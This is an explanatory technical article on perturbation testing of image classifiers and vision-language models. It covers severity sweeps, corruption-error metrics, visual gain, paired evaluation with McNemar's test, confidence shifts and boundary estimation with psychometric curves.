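# Testing vision models by systematically altering their input images

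## What a perturbation test is and where it came from

A perturbation test measures how a computer vision model's performance changes when a tester alters its input images in a controlled way. For example, a tester might give a few hundred unaltered square photographs of dogs to a model that names the main object in a photograph, and count how often it outputs "dog". The tester then covers 20 percent of each photograph with a grey square and counts again, and repeats this at 40, 60 and 80 percent. This gives five accuracy figures, and only the size of the grey square differs between them. A test like this, which changes one property of the image in steps and keeps everything else fixed, is called a perturbation sweep.

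### The parts of a sweep

Every sweep starts from base images (the dog photographs) and an alteration with an adjustable setting (the grey square and its size). The setting at a given step is the severity. The model performs a task, here naming the object, and the tester measures its accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy on the unaltered images is the clean accuracy. The performance drop at a given severity is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy at that severity, in percentage points.

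The remaining part is the easily overlooked assumption that the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. A photo of a dog with a grey square over its hindquarters still shows a dog, so if the model now answers "sofa", the tester counts that as an error.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write the same parts down for models that answer questions about images. In slightly simplified notation, accuracy at severity $s$ is

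$$\mathrm{Acc}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(M(A(I_i, s), Q_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $I_i$ is an image, $Q_i$ is the question about it, and $y_i$ is the right answer. $A(I_i, s)$ is the image after alteration, $M$ is the model, and $g$ extracts the chosen option from the model's text. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only $s$ changes from one step to the next. Some alterations, such as adding noise, are random, so Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed for each image to ensure that anyone who repeats the test gets the same altered image.

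In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) apply one alteration at a time and hold the question and answer options fixed, because with several changes at once nobody can tell which one hurt the model's performance. They accept that this makes the test less realistic, since real photographs are often dark, blurred and badly compressed all at once.

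### When the right answer does not survive

The assumption about the answer is called label preservation. For every base image and every severity in the sweep, the correct answer must be the same for the altered image as for the original. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves the distribution of labels given an image, P(Y|X), the same.

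An alteration can break this by changing the correct answer. For example, mirroring a photograph moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right. Saxena and colleagues altered images from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Turning the images upside down lowered nine models' scores by an average of 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of that loss may be real weakness. But inverting the colours of a photograph turns a red car cyan, and a model that answers "cyan" is marked wrong even though it described its input correctly.

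An alteration can also remove the evidence for an image's label. When the grey square covers 80 percent of the image, it may hide a small dog completely. The image is still labelled "dog", but nothing left in the picture supports that label, so a tester learns little about the model from a wrong answer.

Researchers can check for this in two ways. One is to test people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used about 2,000 human participants to estimate how far each of eight alterations can go before human recognition suffers, and it judges a model only within that range. The other is to train a model on the altered images and see how much accuracy it recovers. Li and colleagues did this with a distortion that pastes image patches over the picture. Accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on a task with 16 possible answers, so the images still contained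 a good deal of usable information. That information may not be what a person would use, as Li and colleagues point out, so this is the weaker check of whether the object is still recognisable.

### The models under test

An image classifier takes an image, computes a score for each class in a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest score. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds.

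For most of the 2010s, the best classifiers were convolutional networks. These networks slide small grids of learned weights across the image and compute a response at each position. Early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. An operation called attention then updates each token's numbers using those of all the other tokens, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer on.

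A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, a vision transformer converts each image into visual tokens, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question.

These designs affect how to interpret a sweep, because a large grey square overwrites whole tokens and leaves the others unchanged, while a blur slightly disturbs every token. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a mild setting of glass blur, which makes a scene look as if it were behind frosted glass, lowered scores on MMBench by 8.1 points, while drastically darkening the image lowered them by 1.6. They suspect that the blur disrupts fine structure inside patches that the transformer has learned to rely on. Severity levels rank only versions of the same alteration, so "low" blur and "high" darkness are not on a common scale. How much worse one picture looks to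 people is also a poor guide to which one the model will get wrong.

### The psychophysical origin

Perturbation sweeps are much older than computer vision. Psychophysics, a branch of experimental psychology, studies how an observer's responses depend on a measured physical stimulus. The experimenter varies the stimulus in steps, records the responses at each step and plots them against the stimulus level. The threshold is the level at which the observer goes from failing to succeeding. A typical example is the amount of added noise at which people can tell the noisy version of an image from two clean copies 75 percent of the time. *Human Perception in Computer Vision* (Dekel, 2017) compares such thresholds, one for each of 1,080 images, with the internal responses of neural networks.

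*PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) turned this procedure into software for testing vision models. Others had already altered images systematically to find weaknesses in object and face detectors. RichardWebster and colleagues added the full psychophysical routine, with the model as the observer. They first choose stimuli for each class, then find the model's "preferred view", the image of that class to which the model gives its highest correct score. They alter that image step by step and plot accuracy against the size of the alteration, producing what psychologists call an item-response curve.

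For photographs, they used 200 levels of each alteration, such as occlusion (hiding part of the image), with most levels close to the original. With 1,000 classes and five convolutional networks, this made about a million images per alteration. They also rendered three-dimensional objects so that they could control size and rotation exactly. When they shrank an object to 20 percent of its original size, every network's accuracy fell to about 60 percent or lower, even though the object's structure was still easy to see. The task was to pick the matching image out of two, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

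Those networks date from 2012 to 2014, so we can learn little from them about current models. The method also has a limitation that applies to any model. The sweep starts from the preferred view, and the photographs came from the networks' own training set, so the curve shows how performance declines from an ideal picture. The model may fail much sooner on an average one.

Researchers still use this approach on much newer systems. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) varied the contrast of a pattern and had VLMs report whether they could detect it, with ten presentations per condition. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) uses another classical method. It presented OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with stimuli of known magnitude and fitted a power law to the model's numerical estimates to describe how they grow with the real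 quantity.

### The corruption benchmark

The second origin is in machine learning. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, meant as a standard test that any laboratory could run on any classifier to compare results. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light such as fog and frost, and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the set.

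Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how a model performs on kinds of damage absent from its training data. The test measures average performance under conditions that occur in ordinary photography, whereas work on adversarial examples involves searching for the alteration that makes a particular model fail. They summarized each model's results in a single figure by comparing its errors with those of an older network.

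This approach is broader and coarser than PsyPhy. Five levels are enough to rank models, but in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the preset levels cover only part of the range from a perfect image to a destroyed one. The same setting can also affect images differently. For example, an increase in brightness can make a dark photograph clearer but wash out a bright one. Shen and colleagues therefore drew settings at random across the whole range and sorted the altered images by how much visual information each had lost. They compared networks with 7,718 human participants and found a larger gap between the two than the five-level benchmarks had indicated.

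The corruptions in ImageNet-C are also no longer new to models, which now train on enormous collections of web images full of blur, noise and compression damage. Li and colleagues argue that high scores on it may reflect exposure rather than robustness. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions. It keeps the five levels of ImageNet-C but tunes them, as a psychophysicist would, so that performance runs from nearly perfect down to chance. In the laboratory comparison with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, reversing what such studies had found a few years earlier.

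Researchers still follow the ImageNet-C pattern of applying each corruption at several severities, even when they don't use the dataset. Sui and colleagues test 13 vision-language models (VLMs) with 19 corruptions at five severities. Saxena and colleagues test 11 VLMs with 42 alterations at three severities, plus seven that are either on or off.

### What a clean score leaves out

Suppose a model correctly names 95 percent of the dogs in an ordinary test set. The set probably includes a few dogs that are half hidden behind furniture, tiny or badly lit. The model could fail on most of these and still score 95 percent. Nobody recorded how much of each dog was visible, so examining the errors won't reveal how much of a dog can be hidden before the model starts to fail. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) describes such a summary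 score as one data point over a mixture of conditions. It gives the example of face detection, which looked solved because people and models had both reached the ceiling of a dataset, until item-response curves showed that people performed much better.

A sweep reveals such differences. It can measure how much performance the model loses at a given severity, or how far the alteration can go before the model stops being good enough. That point is called the boundary condition, and someone has to define "good enough" before finding it. The figures below, for two models in the dog test, are invented.

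| Share of image covered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 95 | 94 | 90 | 45 | 30 |
| Model B, accuracy (%) | 95 | 84 | 75 | 70 | 30 |

The two models have the same clean accuracy and the same average drop over the four altered steps, 30.25 points, but which one tolerates more coverage depends on the accuracy required, which an average of the drops can't show. If the requirement is 80 percent accuracy, A meets it up to at least 40 percent coverage and B only up to somewhere between 20 and 40. If the requirement is 60 percent accuracy, A fails before coverage reaches 60 percent, while B still passes at 60 percent coverage.

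For example, Hu and colleagues require that artificial frost should not reduce a model's recognition accuracy as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (no visual information left). They based this limit on data from human participants. A model that fails the check has lost accuracy somewhere in that range, and finding out where requires a sweep across it.

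The severity at which a model stops meeting its requirement is harder to find than the table suggests. Testing five severity levels only narrows it down to an interval, and performance does not always fall steadily as severity rises. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption sometimes raises a VLM's accuracy, and Saxena and colleagues sometimes saw larger drops with glass blur at the low setting than at the higher ones. Such a model can fail its requirement at one severity and meet it again at a higher one, in which case it has no single boundary.

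## How a drop in performance is measured

Suppose a tester asks a VLM one multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 photographs, and the model gets 900 right. The tester then blurs every photograph and asks the same questions, and the model gets 800 right. Accuracy on the original photographs, called clean accuracy, is 90 percent. Accuracy on the blurred ones is 80 percent, so the performance drop is 10 percentage points.

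A fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent can be reported as a drop of 10 points, a loss of 11 percent of the model's clean accuracy, or a doubling of its error rate from 10 to 20 percent. The choice of measure can change which model appears to degrade more. A second model that falls from 60 to 52 percent drops by only 8 points but loses 13 percent of its clean accuracy. Its error rate grows by a fifth, from 40 to 48 percent.

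A small drop also doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that answers "A" to every question has a drop of zero under any alteration. A drop therefore means little without the model's accuracy on the unaltered images, and researchers have developed several ways of combining the two.

### Corruption error

Some alterations are simply harder than others. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, gets 56.5 percent of the brightened images in ImageNet-C wrong, averaged over the five severities. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with random colours, it gets 92.3 percent wrong. To put such different corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

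$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

A corruption error of 80 percent means the model makes four errors for every five that AlexNet makes. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better.

A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything, including clean images. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each network's clean error at every severity:

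$$\text{Relative } \mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Gaussian noise adds a fine grain over the whole picture. On images with this noise, ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, has a corruption error of 80 percent, so by this measure it is clearly better than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 104 percent, slightly worse than AlexNet's, because the noise raises its error rate by 47 points, from 23.9 to about 71 percent, while AlexNet's rises by 45 points, from 43.5 to 88.6 percent.

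The two measures can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders, as they do with ResNet-50 and ResNet-18.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

ResNet-50 has a better mCE than ResNet-18 but a worse relative mCE. Multiplying their corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates shows that ResNet-50 gets about 61 percent of the corrupted images wrong, against about 67 percent for ResNet-18. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice of the two for use on bad photographs. Relative mCE is meant to show whether newer designs lose less accuracy when the image gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from it that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. DenseNet-121, another convolutional design,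 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both corruption measures, so robustness doesn't depend only on clean accuracy.

The relative measure has two weaknesses. First, it favours weak models, because their error rates have less room to rise. AlexNet starts with an error rate of 43.5 percent, which can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. Second, the measure divides each network's increase in error by AlexNet's. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error rate, so any network that handles compression badly gets a very large ratio. It adds about 40 points to the error rate of SqueezeNet, a very small network. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error for JPEG compression is therefore 229 percent, compared with at most 129 percent for each of the other 14 corruptions. AlexNet's tolerance of JPEG compression thus has a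 large effect on SqueezeNet's average.

An mCE also depends on the reference model. Saxena and colleagues adapted the formula to VLMs and divided by the errors of whichever model had the lowest clean accuracy. On MMBench this was Google's Gemma-3-12B, at 85.3 percent. An mCE of 70 on their benchmark therefore can't be compared with an mCE of 70 on ImageNet-C.

### Visual gain

VLMs can answer some questions without using the image. A model asked "What colour is the ripe banana?" will probably answer "yellow" with or without a picture. It can still get such questions right however the image is altered, so they make its vision seem more robust than it is.

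Saxena and colleagues correct for this by running the test once more with the images removed. The accuracy the model reaches this way is the no-image baseline, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$. Subtracting it from the clean accuracy gives the visual gain, the number of points that the model owes to the images:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

They then divide the drop by the visual gain:

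$$\mathrm{RCE}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}(s)}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%$$

This measure is also called relative corruption error, but it differs from the one Hendrycks and Dietterich defined because it uses each model as its own baseline instead of AlexNet.

If the model tested on the 1,000 photographs gets 40 percent right without any images, its visual gain is 90 − 40 = 50 points. Blurring the photographs lowers its accuracy by 10 points, which is one fifth of that gain. If the model got 70 percent right without images, the visual gain would be 20 points, and the same 10-point drop would be half of it. A loss of 100 percent of the visual gain means the model does no better with the altered images than with none, and a loss above 100 percent means it does worse.

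This measure can also disagree with mCE. On MMBench, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B has an mCE of 70.8, which is better than the 78.2 of the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo2-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B loses 5.2 percent of its visual gain on average, while Molmo2-8B loses 4.4 percent. The two visual gains are almost equal, so the reversal has the same cause as the one between the ResNets. Qwen3-VL-8B starts out more accurate and loses slightly more.

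The ratio becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Saxena and colleagues also tested their models on 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each. Qwen3-VL-4B got 31.5 percent of them right with images and had a visual gain of only 7.1 points. A single question is worth 0.19 points, or 2.6 percent of that gain. On the 869 MMBench questions, where the model's visual gain is 48.2 points, a single question moves the ratio by about a quarter of a percent.

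Two severe distortions each lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's MMMU-Pro score by 7.4 points, more than its visual gain of 7.1 points, so its relative corruption error exceeded 100 percent. Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points is less than two questions. The model's average over all alterations was −6.8 percent, which would mean that damaging the images helped, but the improvement was only about half a point, or two to three questions. Averaging over many alterations doesn't fully protect against such chance errors, because every drop is measured from the same clean score. If the model was a little unlucky on the clean images, all the drops come out too small. With a visual gain this low, the safe conclusion is that the model hardly used the images, and a tester should report the drop in points alongside the ratio.

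### Comparing answers image by image

All the measures so far are calculated from accuracies, and two accuracies don't show which answers changed. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 clean photographs right and 800 of the blurred ones, the number of harmful flips (right answers that became wrong) could be anything from 100 to 200. It is 100 if the model still gets wrong every photograph it originally got wrong, and 200 if it now gets all 100 of those right.

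To find out, the tester has to save the model's answer to every image and match the answer for each clean image with the answer for its altered version. This is called a paired evaluation. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the images into five response states. The last column continues the invented example.

| Response state | Clean image | Altered image | Number of images |
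|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 770 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 130 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 30 |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong answer | 45 |
| Changed error | wrong | different wrong answer | 25 |

The model gets 770 + 130 = 900 images right when they are clean and 770 + 30 = 800 right when they are blurred. The drop equals harmful flips minus corrections, here 130 − 30 = 100 images, or 10 points. Images that the model gets wrong both times don't affect the drop, even if its answer changes. The blur therefore changed the model's answer on 130 + 30 + 25 = 185 images, almost twice the size of the drop.

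The difference matters to anyone who already relies on a model. Of the 900 answers that used to be right, 130 are now wrong, and 30 new correct answers elsewhere do little to make up for that. The corrections also don't show that the model recognizes blurred images better. When a model rates two options almost equally, a slight change to the image can switch its answer in either direction, and some wrong answers will become right by chance.

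The two kinds of flip can almost cancel out. Saxena and colleagues spread out the brightness levels of the MMMU-Pro images, a common way of improving contrast. On average over nine models, this changed 2.7 percent of all answers from right to wrong and 2.6 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly moved even though more than 5 percent of answers had flipped.

A tester can measure how unstable a model's answers are without knowing the right answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a network's top answer differed between neighbouring frames. ResNet-18's top answer differed in 15.6 percent of the steps when the image gradually changed in scale. The count includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

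### Chance and McNemar's test

A drop could be an accident of the particular images in the test. The usual check for paired answers is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the images on which the model was right once and wrong once. If the alteration made no difference overall, an image of this kind would be as likely to be a harmful flip as a correction, like a coin landing heads or tails. With $h$ harmful flips and $r$ corrections, the test statistic is

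$$\chi^2 = \frac{(h-r)^2}{h+r} = \frac{(130-30)^2}{130+30} = 62.5$$

The conventional cut-off is 3.84, which chance alone exceeds less than 5 percent of the time. A value of 62.5 is far above that. It corresponds to 160 tosses of a fair coin splitting 130 to 30, which would practically never happen.

The strength of the evidence for harm depends on the flips as well as the size of the drop. Suppose two other alterations each lower accuracy by one point, or 10 images out of 1,000. The first produces 85 harmful flips and 75 corrections, which gives a statistic of 0.6. Since 160 coin tosses often split that unevenly, this drop is no evidence of harm. The second produces 11 harmful flips and one correction. With so few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. A split at least this lopsided has a probability of about 0.6 percent, so this drop is good evidence of harm.

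Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point drop runs from about 7.6 to 12.4 points. With separate sets of 1,000 photographs for the clean and blurred tests, the interval would run from about 6.9 to 13.1 points.

McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, which ten frames from the same video are not. Repeating the test also produces false positives, so someone who tries 133 alterations that have no effect should still expect six or seven of them to appear statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With enough images, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant, so the test can't replace measuring the size of the drop.

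### Changes in confidence

An alteration can lower a model's confidence in its answers without making them wrong. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Many systems accept an answer if the confidence reaches a fixed threshold and otherwise reject it, for example by passing the image to a person.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with two images of the same class, one possible wrong class and a threshold of 0.8 for accepting an answer. On the clean images, the model gives the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so both answers are right, and the system accepts the one at 0.9. On the altered images, the right class gets 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the wrong class, so the system accepts a wrong answer. How the alteration affected each image depends on which altered result belongs to which clean one.

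| Possible pairing | Clean 0.9 becomes | Clean 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6: still right, no longer accepted | 0.2: wrong and accepted |
| B | 0.2: wrong and accepted | 0.6: still right, still not accepted |

In pairing A, the model's answer to one image stays right, but its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If this happened on every image in a test, accuracy would not change, but the system would go from accepting every answer to accepting none. In pairing B, the model stays just as confident on the image it still gets right, but its answer to another image changes from right to wrong and the system accepts both answers, which is more dangerous than the change in pairing A.

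Accuracy falls from two out of two to one out of two in both pairings, and both contain one harmful flip and one case of retained correctness, so even the five response states can't distinguish them. Wei and colleagues add measures that can. One is lost acceptance, the share of all images that the model gets right both times but that the system accepts only when clean. Another is the share of images that go from an accepted right answer to an accepted wrong one. These are one half and zero in pairing A, and zero and one half in pairing B.

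Sometimes a tester has only the separate results and a few counts, which narrow these quantities to a range. Suppose that the 1,000 photographs are treated as a single class, and that the system accepted 800 of the 900 right answers on clean images and rejected 200 of the 800 right answers on blurred ones. Lost acceptance could then be anywhere from 0 to 200 images. If the tester also knows that the model got 770 images right both times, the minimum rises to 70, because those 770 must include at least 670 that were accepted when clean and at least 170 that were rejected when blurred, so at least 70 images are in both groups.

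Wei and colleagues prove that the counts for the other four response states would not narrow this range any further. Those counts can narrow the range for answers that go from accepted and right to accepted and wrong, and did so in 195 of 450 combinations of model and condition, but the ranges often stayed wide. The simple remedy is to keep the answer and the confidence for every image, since they can't be recovered from a summary later.

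For VLMs, Sui and colleagues convert the model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and compare them before and after the alteration. One of their measures is normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. For example, if the probability of the correct option out of four falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the other three share the rest equally, the model still chooses the correct answer, but the normalised entropy rises from 0.31 to 0.80.

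A model that can't see the object properly ought to be less sure, so more uncertainty isn't always bad. Sui and colleagues therefore also measure how far confidence is from correctness. This distance is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer, and the confidence itself for a wrong one. In the example, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

With these measures, Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption could weaken a model's support for answers that were right all along, even when it raised accuracy. They chose their 849 questions partly because corruption changed the answers of three small models, so such effects are probably rarer in ordinary test sets. They also caution that the option scores are not fully calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that the model is right 80 percent of the time. It is reasonable to compare a model's scores with its own on the same question,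 but not to compare raw confidence between models.

### What an average over alterations conceals

Researchers usually test many alterations and publish one average. This average gives each alteration a weight, which rarely matches how often the alteration occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the world. However, the mean corruption error (mCE) gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, even though a model that processes web images will receive many compressed images and very few with frost.

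Averages also hide rare but large failures. A model that loses 50 points to one alteration and nothing to 49 others has an average drop of one point, the same as a model that loses one point to each of the 50. But if the software that prepares images for the model applies that one alteration, the first model will lose 50 points in use, while the second will lose only one. On MMBench, for example, Molmo2-8B lost an average of 4.4 percent of its visual gain, or about 2 points, but its largest drop was 33.9 points.

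Saxena and colleagues therefore report two further figures across their 133 combinations of alteration and severity. The worst-case drop is the largest drop for any combination. The severe-failure rate is the share of combinations in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For a model with 90 percent clean accuracy, a tenth is 9 points, so the 10-point drop from the blur would count as a severe failure.

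The worst-case drop and the severe-failure rate can rank benchmarks differently. Gemma-3-12B has a worst-case drop of 32.1 points on MMBench and only 9.9 on MMMU-Pro, but its severe-failure rate is 8.3 percent on MMBench and 27.1 percent on MMMU-Pro. The main reason is that the limit for a severe failure depends on clean accuracy. The model gets only 33 percent of the MMMU-Pro questions right, so a loss of 3.3 points, about 18 questions, counts as severe.

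The worst-case drop and the severe-failure rate also depend on which alterations the tester chose. Adding an alteration can raise the worst-case drop but never lower it, and taking the largest of 133 slightly noisy results tends to overstate it. On MMBench, every model's worst case was the strongest setting of an alteration that enlarges the image by interpolation, so the worst-case drops compare the models on only one kind of alteration. The severe-failure rate covers the whole set, but a tester can lower it by adding harmless alterations.

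## Finding the level at which a model stops being reliable

Someone who has to rely on a model usually knows what accuracy they need and wants to find out how much blur or darkness there can be before the model's accuracy drops below that level. This limit is the model's boundary condition.

### Estimating the boundary

As in the dog test, two models with the same clean accuracy and the same average drop can have different boundaries. This second invented example uses five severity levels to show how to estimate each boundary.

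| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B, accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 35 |

Models A and B both average 70 percent. If the requirement is 75 percent, A passes at level 2 and fails at level 3, and a straight line between those two results crosses 75 percent at level 2.5. B passes at level 3 and fails at level 4, and its line crosses at about 3.3, so B tolerates more alteration.

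The straight line is a guess, and it is riskier for B. B loses 45 points somewhere between levels 3 and 4, and it could lose all of them by level 3.1. Someone who relies on the estimate to use B at level 3.2 could get accuracy as high as 90 percent or as low as 45. For A, the worst case between levels 2 and 3 is 70 percent instead of 80, provided its accuracy only falls as the level rises.

A's boundary is uncertain for a different reason, the limited number of test images. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 75 percent has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. A's accuracy falls 10 points per level, so its boundary could be off by about 0.27 levels in either direction. If B's accuracy really fell in a straight line, at 45 points per level, the same margin would move its boundary by only 0.06 levels. More images are therefore most useful when the decline is shallow, while a steep decline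 needs more severity levels around the drop.

A boundary condition is the severity at which a model's accuracy on the whole test set falls below the requirement. It differs from a classifier's decision boundary, which separates images that get one label from images that get another and does not depend on a requirement. For example, as a grey square grows over a photograph of a dog, the image may cross the decision boundary from "dog" to "sofa". Photographs cross at different severities, and some never do. Accuracy falls below the requirement once enough of them have crossed.

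In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Swingler looked for the point at which accuracy drops below 50 percent. Swingler applied 14 alterations, in 30 steps each, to 590 ImageNet photographs and tested three convolutional networks on the results. ResNet-50's accuracy fell below 50 percent when small black rectangles had changed only 3 percent of the pixels. When the colours were faded to grey, all three networks kept an accuracy of around 80 percent even with no colour left. The photographs came from the networks' training data, and Swingler kept only those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so the networks would probably fail sooner on new photographs.

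### The psychometric curve

Psychophysicists fit a smooth curve, called the psychometric curve, to all their results, whereas a straight line between two severity levels ignores the results at every other level. The curve shows how the share of right answers grows with the strength of a stimulus. Its floor is the score expected from guessing, such as 25 percent on questions with four options. Its ceiling is the score on the clearest stimuli, which is often below 100 percent because observers make some mistakes even on these. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the curve reaches a chosen height, and the slope is how quickly it rises there.

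For a stimulus of strength $c$, the curve is

$$\psi(c) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(c)$$

where $\gamma$ is the floor, $1-\lambda$ is the ceiling, and $F$ rises from 0 to 1. A common choice for $F$ is the Weibull function:

$$F(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ moves the curve towards stronger stimuli, and a larger $\beta$ makes it steeper. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the 50 percent threshold comes from setting $F(c)$ to one half:

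$$e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta} = \ln 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_{50} = \alpha\,(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.10 and $\beta$ is 2, the 50 percent threshold is 0.083. It differs from $\alpha$ because the function equals $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, at $c = \alpha$ for any $\beta$.

In a perturbation sweep, accuracy usually falls as severity $s$ rises, so the curve runs the other way:

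$$\mathrm{Acc}(s) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,e^{-(s/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

Setting this equal to the required accuracy $p$ and solving for $s$ gives the boundary condition:

$$s^{*} = \alpha\left[\ln\frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{p-\gamma}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

For example, suppose the questions have four options, the ceiling is 95 percent, and the fit for a grey square gives $\alpha$ = 60 percent coverage and $\beta$ = 4. The boundary for a requirement of 75 percent accuracy is then $60 \times (\ln 1.4)^{1/4}$, or about 46 percent coverage. There is no solution if the requirement is above the ceiling, because the model fails it even on clean images, or below the floor, because guessing already meets it.

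The slope of the curve means something different for models than for people. A person may see a faint pattern once and miss it the next time, which flattens the curve. A model that always gives the same answer to the same image has no such variation, so its curve slopes only because the model fails on some images at lower severities than on others. A very steep curve means that it fails on nearly all of them at about the same severity.

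A fitted Weibull curve can also hide a real dip in a model's accuracy that is followed by a recovery, because the function can only rise or only fall. Plotting the measured accuracies next to the curve is safer.

### Contrast thresholds in vision-language models

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* applied this method to eight open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters and one proprietary model. The stimuli were images of random noise, filtered so that each contained light and dark patches of roughly one size. Finer patches mean a higher spatial frequency, which is measured in cycles per degree of the visual field. Each frequency had 160 contrast values, evenly spaced from 0 (uniform grey) to 0.8.

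The model got an image and a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" The researchers tested each combination of frequency, contrast and wording with ten different noise images, and the share of "yes" answers gave one point on the psychometric curve. They fitted a separate Weibull function for each frequency and wording and took the contrast at the 50 percent point as the threshold. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a model with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50.

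Human contrast sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree and declines at lower and higher frequencies. Some models had a similar peak, while others had curves that were flat or only rose or fell. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest to the human curve in shape, with a correlation of 0.86. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest in overall level, but its correlation was only 0.54. No model matched people in both shape and level. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest correlation, 0.31, so the bigger model did not have more human-like contrast vision.

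The study also tested 25 wordings of the question, for example with "texture" or "structure" in place of "pattern". The wording made a large difference to the InternVL2.5 models' answers even though the images stayed the same, while LLaVA-1.5-7B answered more consistently. A threshold measured with a single wording may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model's vision. The researchers averaged each model's results over all 25 wordings. Consistency alone is not a sign of good vision, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.

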